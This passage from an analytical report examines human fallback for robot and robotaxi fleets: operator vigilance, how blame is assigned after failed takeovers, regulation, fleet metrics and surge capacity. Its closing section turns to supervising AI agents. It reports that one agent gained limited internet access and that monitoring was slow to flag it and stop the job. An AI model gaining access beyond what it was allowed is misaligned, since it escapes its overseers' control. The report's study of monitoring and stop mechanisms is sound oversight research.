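|---|---|
| Holding course, height and speed by hand | Mostly intact, with some rustiness |
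| Navigating without the flight computer | 15 of 16 made at least one significant error |
| Noticing a faulty altimeter | All 16 remarked on a problem |
| Comparing it with the other altimeters | 11 of 16 did so |
| Keeping the assigned height despite the fault | 4 of 16 did so |
| Avoiding a near-stall when all airspeed readings failed | 1 of 16 did so |

The pilots could still fly the aircraft, but many had trouble working out where they were or what had failed. Those whose thoughts wandered more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and took longer to recover from the airspeed failure. This fits the idea that following along with the automation preserves these skills, but less attentive people may simply make more mistakes. The study had no comparison group of pilots who normally fly without automation, so it can't show how much skill the 16 pilots had lost.

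Manual skills may also fade if practice is rare enough. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual instrument approach. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew it less precisely than short-haul pilots.

There is little comparable evidence for robot operators. The Las Vegas study of remote driving linked inexperience to safety-related events, but it doesn't show how quickly driving skill fades without practice. The pilots' results suggest that an operator who rarely takes direct control will probably remember how to move the robot's hand, but may be slow to work out why it isn't responding.

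In the example fleet, ordinary work gives operators little practice with rare emergencies. If 1 request in 100,000 involves a robot that has fallen on someone, the fleet's 100 requests an hour include about nine such cases a year. Each of the 38 people who staff its eight desks would handle one about every four years on average, and about 79 per cent of them would see none in a given year. If all failures, including these, fell to a tenth of their current rate and the company kept only the 10 people needed for two desks, each would handle one about every 11 years.

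### What the companies do

The companies' letters describe quite different working days.

| Company | Working time | Breaks | Attention and fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week | Lunch and further breaks, away from the desk | Fatigue training, time off for fatigue, protected reporting |
| May Mobility | 6 hours 55 minutes of active work | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch | Questionnaire and manager's check before each shift, phones out of reach |
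| Tesla | 7.5 hours in the seat, at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch | Software that detects inattention |
| Waymo | Typically nine-hour shifts, some overnight | Agents can log out when tired | Programme that assesses mental overload, no personal devices |

Motional, Nuro and Zoox gave no shift lengths, though Zoox says its operators take regular breaks and supervisors monitor them in real time.

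Aurora's 12-hour shifts stand out, but the time between breaks also matters. Tesla's operators get three breaks in 7.5 hours, so they work for almost two hours at a time on average, while May Mobility's never have to work more than 75 minutes without a break. All of these exceed Bainbridge's half hour, but that limit is for continuous watching, and these operators mostly respond to requests. None of the letters reports how often operators make mistakes at different points in a shift. An auditor should ask for that figure, particularly for the last hours of Aurora's night shift, because tiredness and the time of day also affect vigilance.

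Waymo could reduce night work by having its centres in the Philippines handle many overnight requests during their day and evening, since 9 p.m. in Arizona is noon there. The specialists who deal with collisions all work in the United States, so some of them would still have to work at night.

Tesla doesn't explain how its software detects inattention. If it only checks where operators look, the drone experiment suggests it would flag some of the best ones. Measuring how quickly and correctly operators respond would be more useful.

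Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires remedial training before the agent returns to live work. This keeps agents who have gaps in their knowledge away from the cars, but it also gives agents a reason to hide answers they are unsure of. Aurora protects employees who report fatigue or safety concerns, and investigates whether its tools or procedures contributed to an error. Aurora's approach is more likely to reveal a badly worded question or a poor camera view.

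### What helps

**Planted test cases** are the most direct remedy for operators approving plans out of habit. The company mixes recorded scenes with known answers into the queue, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. If an operator approves all 20 wrong plans planted over a few weeks, the habit is obvious.

Planted cases also make wrong plans less rare. If 1 in 1,000 of the example fleet's requests contains a wrong plan, adding 11 planted ones an hour raises the share to about 1 in 10. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 16 per cent of targets at that rate and 30 per cent at 1 in 100. The planted cases would add 33 minutes of operator work an hour, an increase of 11 per cent. Software should hold them back whenever real requests are waiting, and must never send operators' answers to them to a robot.

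Bainbridge warns against artificially raising the computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. The company should therefore tell operators that it plants some of the cases, and identify each planted case as soon as they have answered it.

**Simulator practice** is the obvious way to prepare operators for emergencies that each of them meets once every four years. If each of the 38 operators practised 12 emergencies four times a year, for 10 minutes each time, it would take about 300 hours a year in total, less than half a per cent of their working time. Bainbridge notes that a crude simulator can teach how a system behaves, but fast, accurate reactions require a realistic one. For this fleet, it might be enough to practise giving advice with recorded video and direct control with a real robot in a mock kitchen.

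Practice scenarios have to vary. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their airline's training did no better than those who had not, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures. May Mobility turns real sessions that could have gone better into simulations, which is a good source of new scenarios. Casner and colleagues also cite a 1971 experiment in which pilots' memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly after four months without flying. Waymo recertifies its agents every six months, which may be too long a gap for emergencies they don't otherwise meet.

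**Rotation and breaks** are reasonably well supported for monitoring jobs. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which rest at least partly restored vigilance, and others in which people did better when they controlled the pace. Anyone who watches live video should change tasks within half an hour. Rewards improved performance only briefly, so bonuses should not replace breaks.

Adding a second person may help little if both look at the same screen together. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews in a simulated cockpit made about as many errors from trusting automation as people working alone. This is another reason to have the second operator answer without seeing the first operator's answer.

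**Mixing easy and hard work** has weaker evidence, since researchers have not consistently found that a moderate workload prevents the decrement. It is still worth trying, because the people in the drone experiment looked for extra work. Operators could use quiet periods to do the random checks for missed failures. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in each shift. In a home, this would put a stranger in control of a robot that didn't need help, so operators should practise on the company's own robots.

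## Deciding who answers for a failed takeover

Even well-trained, well-rested operators will sometimes get a takeover wrong. They are easy to blame because the company has the operator's name and a record of the mistake. It takes much longer to find out who worded a confusing question or decided how many robots one person should serve.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can take the blame for an automated system they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation. Elish argues that responsibility has stayed with the nearest human even though control has spread to software, designers and managers.

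One of Elish's two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes were useless because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they relied on a misleading indirect one, concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline, although managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters that started it.

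The other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and a pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. Neither pilot could feel the other's inputs through the control sticks. The stall warning stopped at extreme angles and came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, though Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor on other aircraft.

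Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handoff then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. A robot company could create the same problem by defining its robot as safe whenever the robot has sent a help request.

The human operator doesn't always get the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't have known about the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly in the first days after a highly publicised accident.

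A few well-chosen cases can't show how common the pattern is, and the official reports on both accidents did discuss design. But an experiment by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) supports the idea. When people judged crashes in which a human and an automated car shared control and both made mistakes, they blamed the human more.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Software was driving, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) examines the driver, the software and the company.

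According to the NTSB, the driver was streaming a television show throughout the trip and spent about a third of it looking down. Earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. At 45 mph, a car covers more than 500 metres in that time. She looked up only about a second before impact. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start a response that prevented the collision.

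The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. It also could not anticipate that a pedestrian might cross the road outside a crossing. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and then to brake hard only if it could still avoid the crash. By a rough calculation, braking at the system's limit as soon as it recognised the emergency could have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 20 mph.

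Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking to prevent possible radar interference. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two people to one. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

Of the NTSB's 19 findings, two concern the driver's inattention and seven are criticisms of Uber's decisions. Yet the statement of probable cause begins with the driver's failure to watch the road and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. The NTSB doesn't assign legal fault, and US law keeps its reports out of civil damages cases. But people who read about the causes in the news can easily take their order as a judgment of who was at fault.

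The legal outcome was more lopsided. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with the victim's family. Polk (2019), a prosecutor from a neighbouring county, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, in a short letter that gives no reasons. The driver was charged with negligent homicide and pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023. Billeaud (2023) reports in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* that she was sentenced to three years' supervised probation. Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program, not the show, and that Uber shared the blame for sending her out alone.

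*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the *Arizona State Law Journal*, asks whether anyone in the Uber operator's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. The NTSB's timings suggest that she didn't need to. She had a clear view, a brake pedal and enough time, so she is not a clear example of someone with little control. But Uber had given one person a monitoring job that people are known to do badly and removed much of the protection against a lapse. It was fair for her to answer for her distraction, but it is harder to defend an outcome in which no one at the company had to answer for those decisions in a criminal court.

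### When the person is somewhere else

A remote operator usually has less control than the driver in Tempe. The operator joins partway through, sees a delayed and incomplete picture, and may only be able to answer a question. That makes it easier to blame the operator for something the system caused. But a robot that has stopped safely gives the operator time to look properly, so a careless answer can be harder to excuse than a late reaction in a moving car.

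Remote takeover also changes who holds the evidence. In Tempe, police could examine the driver and the car at the scene. After a failed remote takeover, nearly all the evidence is on the employer's computers, and the employer may itself be at fault.

Distance could even prevent anyone from being held responsible for a failed takeover. The operator who misjudged the school bus in Austin was in Michigan. Senator Markey's office found that Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with operators overseas, and Texas police would struggle to question or prosecute an operator in the Philippines.

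### How people described the Austin mistake

Coverage of the Austin operator's wrong answer only partly followed Elish's pattern. School Bus Fleet put "human error" in its headline. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) named the vehicles in its headline and mentioned the operator only in the text. It also reported that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes before Waymo's December recall.

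Officials also looked beyond the operator. The NTSB made Waymo and the school district parties to its investigation and intends to issue safety recommendations. NHTSA's inquiry concerns Waymo's software repair, according to Reuters. Koopman had questioned the company's testing and the leniency of state regulators before the operator's role became public.

The operator was probably protected by the many earlier violations, which one wrong answer couldn't explain, and by the fact that nobody was hurt. If a car had struck a child on its first known illegal pass, the operator might have been blamed far more.

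### Why operators should keep some responsibility

Operators can be negligent, for example by approving a movement without looking or watching a film during a live session. They can avoid such failures, and some would take less care if they never faced consequences for their mistakes.

Koopman argues in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* that companies also have an incentive to do the opposite of what Elish describes and blame the machine for operators' mistakes. A negligence claim requires the victim to show that someone failed to take reasonable care, while a product liability claim usually requires proof that the product was defective, which is expensive and harder to win against a large manufacturer. If a company can present every operator's mistake as a product problem, the victim loses the simpler claim.

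Calling the operator's input "advice" can help a company avoid responsibility. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* lists questions such as whether an object is really a person, and whether a car may move after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian. Anyone who answers these questions is making a driving decision, even without a steering wheel. This argument is persuasive when the robot relies on the answer, but less so when it can check the answer and reject it.

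The law can hold operators to a duty of care without making them pay the damages themselves. In many legal systems, an employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work, so the victim can claim from the company without proving a fault in its software.

Punishing individuals does little to prevent the next mistake, however. In the example fleet, if a wrong answer would be dangerous in 5 of the 100 hourly requests and operators get 2 per cent of those wrong, they make 876 dangerous mistakes a year. Making one of the 38 operators perfect would prevent about 23 of them. A clearer question or a better camera view that halved everyone's error rate would prevent 438. The company should therefore carry most of the responsibility, because it can prevent most of the mistakes.

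### A test for fair blame

*Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) proposes holding the remote assistant and the employer accountable only to the extent that they contributed to the harm in ways they could have avoided. Four conditions help decide what an operator could have avoided.

| Condition | The operator had it if | Safety driver in Tempe | Operator in Austin |
|---|---|---|---|
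| Enough time | A careful person could have understood the scene and acted before the harm | Yes | Probably, since the car had stopped |
| Enough information | The view showed what mattered and the question was clear | Yes | Unknown view, and a question that combined two |
| Enough authority | The person could stop the robot or decline to decide | Yes | Unknown whether "cannot tell" was an option |
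| A bearable workload | An ordinary person could do the job well for the whole shift | Doubtful | Unknown |

If all four conditions hold, the operator should answer for a careless mistake. If one is missing, whoever could have provided it, usually the company, should answer instead. But operators can't use a missing condition as an excuse if they caused it themselves. The driver in Tempe, for example, can't argue that one second was too little time, because she had spent the previous five looking down.

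The test works best on single actions. At Nogales, it is fair to hold the Predator pilot responsible for skipping the checklist. The pilot deserves much less blame for not working out why the aircraft was losing altitude, because the console made the cause so hard to see.

Investigators who know how an accident ended tend to think the danger was obvious. To reduce this bias, the company runs a substitution test, in which other trained operators who don't know the outcome see the same recording at the same speed and answer the same question. If many of them give the same wrong answer, the design is at fault. If 20 operators all get it right, individual carelessness becomes more likely, though the result is still compatible with an error rate of up to 14 per cent among such operators (a 95 per cent upper limit).

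### Whom the law holds answerable

Road laws put most of the responsibility on companies, but they treat remote staff differently.

| Law | Who mainly answers | What it requires of remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| California's rules of April 2026 | The manufacturer that holds the permit | Licence and training requirements, with separate definitions of a remote driver and a remote assistant |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The company behind the self-driving system and, if nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operating company | Left largely to later regulations |
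| Germany's autonomous driving law of 2021 | The vehicle's keeper and its manufacturer, with some duties for a "technical supervisor" | A technical qualification and a driving licence, under the 2022 ordinance |

California's distinction between driving and assisting is useful because the two jobs need different skills. The 30-second limit for emergency calls makes the company responsible for staffing, since no individual operator could meet the limit alone. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, so they don't need to find an individual to cite.

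The UK Act makes it an offence for these companies to withhold or falsify safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. It also protects a person in the vehicle from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but this protection doesn't cover someone who drives remotely. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it will work.

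Germany's law comes closest to meeting the four conditions. The supervisor can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The vehicle must give the supervisor the data and time needed to decide, and must not carry out an instruction that would endanger people. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor. But the law doesn't limit how many vehicles one supervisor can oversee, and the engineering qualification it requires doesn't make supervisors better at spotting a folded stop arm.

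Senator Markey has announced a bill to regulate remote operators across the United States. If Congress hasn't passed it when the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

These road laws don't cover a humanoid in a kitchen, so their licence and training requirements don't apply to the person steering it, but general law still does. In the European Union, a new product liability directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, which should help victims who can't see a robot's logs.

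The EU's new machinery regulation, due to apply from January 2027, is more specific. Where autonomous mobile machines have a remote supervisor, the supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation. The supervisory function may only let the supervisor start or stop the machine or bring it to a safe state. That limit is sensible for a factory cart, but it is hard to see how it fits a home robot whose operator also takes over to finish chores such as washing dishes.

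In American workplaces, an injured employee can usually claim workers' compensation without proving fault, but generally can't sue the employer. The employee may still be able to sue the robot's maker or an outside company that supplied the operator. In a home, the nearest human may be the owner. A company could point out that the owner approved the session, left a toy on the floor or was piloting the robot. The same four conditions should apply to the owner, who has probably had no training.

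### What to log and agree before deployment

Without good records, nobody can apply the test. Germany's law already requires vehicles to store commands sent from outside, along with connection data such as latency and bandwidth. A robot company should also record:

- **Time:** when the robot sent the request, when the picture appeared, when the operator answered and when the robot acted. The clocks should agree to within a tenth of a second, since Cruise's robotaxi began dragging the pedestrian less than two seconds after the impact.
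- **Information:** what the operator's screen actually showed, including frozen or missing frames, with the exact question and the possible answers.
- **Authority:** who had control at each moment, which commands were available, and whether the robot accepted, changed or rejected the answer.
- **Workload:** how many requests were waiting, how long the operator had worked since the last break, and any target for speed.

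The log should also include the software version and the robot's own estimate before and after the answer. Investigators need to know if the robot was 95 per cent sure that a bus was loading children and moved anyway.

Storage is manageable. At 33 Mbps, a three-minute session takes up about 740 megabytes, so the example fleet's 2,400 daily sessions need 1.8 terabytes, or about 53 terabytes over 30 days. Privacy is a harder problem because the recordings are made in people's homes. The company could delete each recording after 30 days unless the owner, the operator or anyone injured reports a problem. It should encrypt the recordings and log everyone who opens one.

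The company shouldn't be the only party able to preserve or read the evidence. An insurer or another outside body could hold a protected copy of the log, and operators should be able to see the records of their own sessions if someone accuses them of a mistake.

Before the first robot starts work, the contracts should name the company that employs the operators, the insurer that pays a victim first and the executive who can halt the fleet. If a contractor supplies the operators, the robot company should still answer to the victim and then recover the contractor's share. Otherwise an injured person may have to wait while the two companies argue about whether the question sent to the operator or the operator's answer was wrong. Operators also need a written promise that the company won't punish them for choosing "cannot tell" or stopping a robot in good faith, and that it will pay for their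 legal defence unless they acted recklessly.

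## Testing whether the fallback holds as the fleet grows

A good log shows what went wrong in one takeover. To learn whether the fallback works in general, and whether it will still work with ten times as many robots, a company has to measure it across the whole fleet and test it under rare conditions.

### What to measure and who publishes it

| Measure | What it reveals | What the seven companies Senator Markey questioned publish |
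|---|---|---|
| Help requests per robot-hour | The ordinary workload | No rates |
| Failures that robots never report | How much trouble operators never hear about | Nothing |
| Time to help, at the 50th and 99th percentiles | The typical case and the slow ones | Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" |
| Wrong answers | How often operators mislead the robot | No rates |
| Harm after a takeover | Whether help makes things worse | Crash reports, without the number of takeovers |
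| Surge capacity | How many requests operators can clear when many robots ask at once | Plans, but no figures |

Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all audit samples of their operators' work, so they could estimate error rates. Motional states in its letter that remote assistance has never contributed to a crash or near-miss, but without the number of requests, it is unclear whether this reflects good performance or little use.

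The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wants to know how often humans intervene, because that would show how autonomous the vehicles are. All seven companies withheld the figure. Waymo argues in its letter that the raw number isn't material to understanding its software's performance, and that disclosing it would help competitors.

Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned*, make a better case against using the number of requests to operators as a safety score. They wrote the report for MITRE, an American research organisation, with support from the industry. In their example, a vehicle blocks a two-lane road, and a robotaxi must cross a double yellow line to pass it. One company's cars ask an operator for permission, while another company lets identical cars decide for themselves. The first company records far more requests but may have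 the safer system.

This is a good reason not to rank companies by number of requests, but regulators and auditors still need the figure because they can't check staffing without knowing the workload. Companies could avoid misleading comparisons by publishing the number of requests of each type and the time operators spend on each.

Rudin and colleagues propose ten other measures, including how long stopped vehicles take to move again, how often a local team has to recover a vehicle, and how often an incident recurs after the company has identified the problem. These cover visible trouble well but miss wrong answers that happen to do no harm and failures that nobody notices.

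The slow cases matter most in judging time to help. With the example fleet's eight operators and 100 requests an hour, the median wait for an operator is zero, but the 99th percentile is about 2 minutes and 50 seconds, so one robot an hour waits longer than that.

### California's reports of immobilised vehicles

According to the California State Assembly, the state's new reports of stuck vehicles partly replace its disengagement reports, which counted how often a test vehicle's automated mode switched off. A stop counts as an "immobilisation" in the new reports only if someone has to retrieve or drive the vehicle.

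*AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from the California Department of Motor Vehicles, sets the reporting deadlines. Companies that test without a driver must report monthly, and those with a deployment permit must report quarterly. The first quarterly reports were due by 30 September 2026. The memo gives no date for making the results public.

California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* has fields for the time, coordinates and length of the stop, and for what the company tried before someone moved the vehicle. It has no field for when the vehicle requested help or when an operator answered, so a 40-minute stop could mean a long wait for an operator or for a tow truck.

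The definition could also miss most of a surge. In the San Francisco blackout, more than 96 per cent of the long stops ended with the Waymo car driving on, so those stops probably wouldn't count. But the form lists an operator's command as one way of moving a vehicle, so companies may interpret the rule differently.

The form's category for incidents with multiple vehicles applies only if they block a lane within 50 metres of each other, so it wouldn't cover a fault that stopped a hundred cars at a hundred distant junctions. Regulators could still find the pattern in the times and coordinates. Rudin and colleagues' measure would make the pattern easier to see, because it times every unplanned stop in the road until the vehicle moves again or someone recovers it.

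### Whether staff must grow with the fleet

Waymo argues that staff numbers don't have to grow in proportion to the fleet. It reports in its letter that better software has materially reduced requests per mile, and it expects further reductions. The cars also resolve the vast majority of requests before an operator answers.

Waymo's fleet had just over 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives a total of 4,488 in November. If about 70 operators are still on duty at a time, each covers about 64 vehicles instead of 43.

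Waymo's claim is plausible, but it has published no figures to support it, and requests per mile can fall even if the software doesn't improve. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives carry no passenger. If empty cars can take easier routes, more empty driving lowers the average number of requests per mile. Expansion may raise it again, since *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reports that the cars keep meeting unexpected situations as they enter more cities.

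The critics are more concerned about days when many cars need help at once. Koopman told Fortune that the San Francisco blackout exposed an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Koopman thought Waymo lacked the capacity to help so many cars and should have suspended service as soon as they had trouble. Koopman also asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

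In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith suggests that poor handling of the queue may have made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would have. Some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so operators may have needed to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Smith presents this as speculation, but it is consistent with Waymo later telling the city that it had set up a way to prioritise requests.

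Both sides can be right, because the number of requests on an ordinary day and the size of a surge depend on different things.

### Ten times the robots, the same eight operators

Suppose the example fleet grows to 10,000 robots while failures fall from 1 task in 100 to 1 in 1,000:

$$10{,}000 \text{ robots} \times 10 \text{ tasks per hour} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000}=100 \text{ failures per hour}$$

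The workload hasn't changed, so the same eight operators, each covering 1,250 robots, are enough on ordinary days. The mean wait is still 10 seconds.

Now suppose 30 per cent of the fleet asks for help at once. The time to clear the backlog is

$$T_{\text{clear}}=\frac{fN}{c\mu-\lambda}=\frac{0.3\times10{,}000}{8\times20-100}=50\text{ hours}$$

where $f$ is the share of robots that get stuck, $N$ is the number of robots, $c$ is the number of operators, $\mu$ is the number of requests each can handle per hour and $\lambda$ is the number of routine requests per hour. With 1,000 robots, it took five hours.

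Better robots keep $\lambda$ low, but they don't necessarily reduce $f$, which depends on what the robots share, such as a mobile network, a map or a software version. For example, a robot that drops a tenth as many plates may be just as likely to need help in a power cut.

The result is very sensitive to the other assumptions.

| Change to the calculation | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|
| None | 50 hours |
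| Stuck robots cause no routine requests while they wait | 41 hours |
| Each stuck robot has to ask twice | 100 hours |
| All requests take 4 minutes instead of 3 | 150 hours |
| All requests take 5 minutes | Never, while routine requests continue |
| The company pauses new work | 19 hours |
| Stuck robots need only 30 seconds of help each | 8 hours |
| 90 per cent of stuck robots recover without an operator | 5 hours |
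| 80 operators instead of eight | 2 hours |
| Pause, 30-second answers and 90 per cent recovery together | 19 minutes |

Hiring in proportion to the fleet works, but the 80 operators would be busy only 6 per cent of the time on ordinary days. It is cheaper to use robots that can recover by themselves and to be willing to pause new work. Prioritising urgent requests helps less than it did in the smaller fleet. If 150 of the 3,000 stuck robots are blocking an exit or an ambulance, eight operators need 56 minutes to reach them all, even if they do nothing else.

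The ordinary-day result is also fragile. If failures fell only fivefold, there would be 200 requests an hour, more than the 160 that eight operators can handle. False alarms are a bigger problem because they grow with the number of tasks, even when failures don't. The original fleet's imperfect detector would now send 5,085 requests an hour, enough to occupy 254 operators.

The 50-hour backlog could barely show up in annual statistics. It would delay about 8,000 of the year's roughly 879,000 requests, including the routine ones that arrive while it lasts. Because that is just under 1 per cent, the 99th percentile of waiting time for the year would be only about five minutes, even though some robots would wait almost 19 hours. Companies should therefore also report the longest wait and the figures for the worst hour.

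### A test programme

Rudin and colleagues recommend training staff for several incidents at once and holding tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an emergency. These exercises help find gaps in a plan, but a company needs live tests to measure how long robots would wait.

1. **Unannounced drills.** Staff cause a failure on a test robot, such as a jammed drawer, without warning the operators, and time every step until help takes effect. In 20 drills, there is only an 18 per cent chance of seeing even one of the slowest 1 per cent of responses. About 300 drills raise that to 95 per cent.
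2. **Cut links.** Engineers disconnect a robot in the middle of a task, then one mobile carrier, then a whole control centre. If the eight operators work in two equal centres and one fails, the other four can handle only 80 of the 100 hourly requests. Waymo and Zoox say they can move work between centres, but Rudin and colleagues warn that operators trained for one area may find it hard to adapt to another.
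3. **Planted wrong suggestions.** Test staff give robots at a closed site dangerous advice, such as a path through a glass door. This checks the companies' assurance that their software rejects such advice. If a robot rejects all of 300 varied suggestions, its failure rate on similar ones is probably below 1 per cent. Operators should also receive wrong plans to reject.
4. **A simulated city-wide fault.** An off-duty team receives 3,000 simulated requests on a copy of the control system, along with calls from emergency services. The simulation has to include where each robot is, because some can't move until others do. The company should run the test at the next planned fleet size before it adds the robots.

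Before testing, the company should decide when to stop a drill and when to pause new work. A drill should end at once if it delays a real request. When to pause new work depends on how long a robot can safely wait. If that is 30 minutes, eight operators can clear 80 requests in time, so the company should pause new work before 80 are waiting. Zoox similarly monitors how busy its operators are and can make fewer robotaxis available.

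A pause can't help robots that are already stuck, so fleet size needs a limit as well. If a share $u$ of the stuck robots needs an operator, the largest fleet that eight operators can clear within the safe waiting time $T_{\text{safe}}$ is

$$N_{\max}=\frac{c\mu T_{\text{safe}}}{fu}=\frac{8\times20\times0.5}{0.3\times u}$$

If every stuck robot needs an operator, the fleet is limited to about 267 robots, or 33 per operator instead of 1,250, even with no routine requests. To run 10,000 robots, the company would have to show that at least 97.3 per cent of stuck robots can recover without an operator. The blackout figures don't show this for Waymo, because some of the cars that drove on may have needed an answer from an operator first.

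California could enforce such a limit for robotaxis. The DMV could previously only suspend or revoke a permit, but it can now restrict a company's fleet size, area, road types or hours. To get a restriction lifted, a company has to submit data on how it fixed the problem, and results from these tests would be good evidence.

### What the TÜV SÜD audit covered

According to Waymo's letter, TÜV SÜD's audit of the company covered training, daily practice, cybersecurity and whether the work counted as remote assistance. Waymo (2025) announced that November that the audit included several days of observation at a site.

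TÜV SÜD compared the programme with SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023), which defines remote assistance, outlines a process for it, gives examples of situations that might prompt a request for it, and makes suggestions on training. A company can follow all of its guidance and still have too few operators to handle a power cut.

Neither the announcement nor the letter mentions a test with more requests than the operators could handle. The blackout came the month after the announcement. Emergency dispatchers spent long periods on hold that evening, even though TÜV SÜD had also evaluated Waymo's programme for first responders. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo trains its operators and follows its procedures, but not that it can handle a surge in requests.

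A newer guide, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), covers how companies train, qualify and assess operators, so the next audit should use it. The auditor should also choose the time of a surge drill, watch it and receive the raw logs.

### When fallback stops being oversight

In the enlarged example fleet, the robots work a combined 600,000 minutes each hour, and operators watch 300 of those minutes, or 0.05 per cent. The robots' own software chooses which minutes the operators see, so they can be excellent at answering requests and still not know that thousands of robots are doing something wrong.

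Random checks let operators find failures independently of the detector, but each check finds fewer as robots improve. With the imperfect detector, almost 95,000 tasks an hour produce no request, and 10 of those are unreported failures. Checking 100 of those tasks an hour would find one missed failure about every four days, compared with one every nine hours in the original fleet. Operators therefore also need complaints, injury reports and calls from the public, and someone has to look for patterns in them.

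*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November 2026. Waymo updated the software on 6 November, but within days three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. It is unclear whether any of the cars requested help, but if a car doesn't recognise that a lane is closed, the closure won't trigger a request.

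Restrictions on the whole fleet then removed the cars from the hazard. California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

The larger the fleet, the faster someone has to make that decision. Suppose each robot does ten tasks an hour and a faulty update makes 1 task in 10,000 injure someone. On average, 1,000 robots would cause one injury an hour, and 10,000 would cause ten. If the company sent the update to only 100 robots at first, they would cause one injury every ten hours. It would then take 30 hours to have a 95 per cent chance of even one injury, so the company should look for near-misses too.

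Operators also need a command that stops the fleet safely and the authority to use it without waiting for an executive. Stopping every robot where it stands could repeat the Wuhan jam, so the robots should put down what they are holding, move out of the way and start nothing new. If operators can't discover a problem that the robots haven't reported, or can't stop the fleet before the harm spreads, they can help individual robots but can't oversee the fleet, and the company needs to provide oversight some other way.

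## Applying the lessons to supervision of AI agents

People who supervise software agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, have many of the same problems as robot operators. A coding agent, for example, reads and edits a company's code and runs commands, and may ask a person for approval. That person still has to notice trouble, understand it and act before it does harm.

### How quickly a person can stop an agent

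OpenAI has built a central system for stopping the AI models in its research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, a limit the company restated in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. 日本時事新聞's summary of that document, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that the delay arises because the system briefly stores each job's permission to run instead of checking it every time. OpenAI is trying to cut the delay to zero.

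Output also stops if the central system fails, much as a robot should stop when it stops receiving a heartbeat. This is a sound design, but the 35 seconds cover only the last step in the time to help. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring took up to 15 minutes to flag an agent that had gained limited internet access. A person began looking three minutes later, and the job stopped two and a half hours after that. A 35-second stop would be less than half a per cent of that total time.

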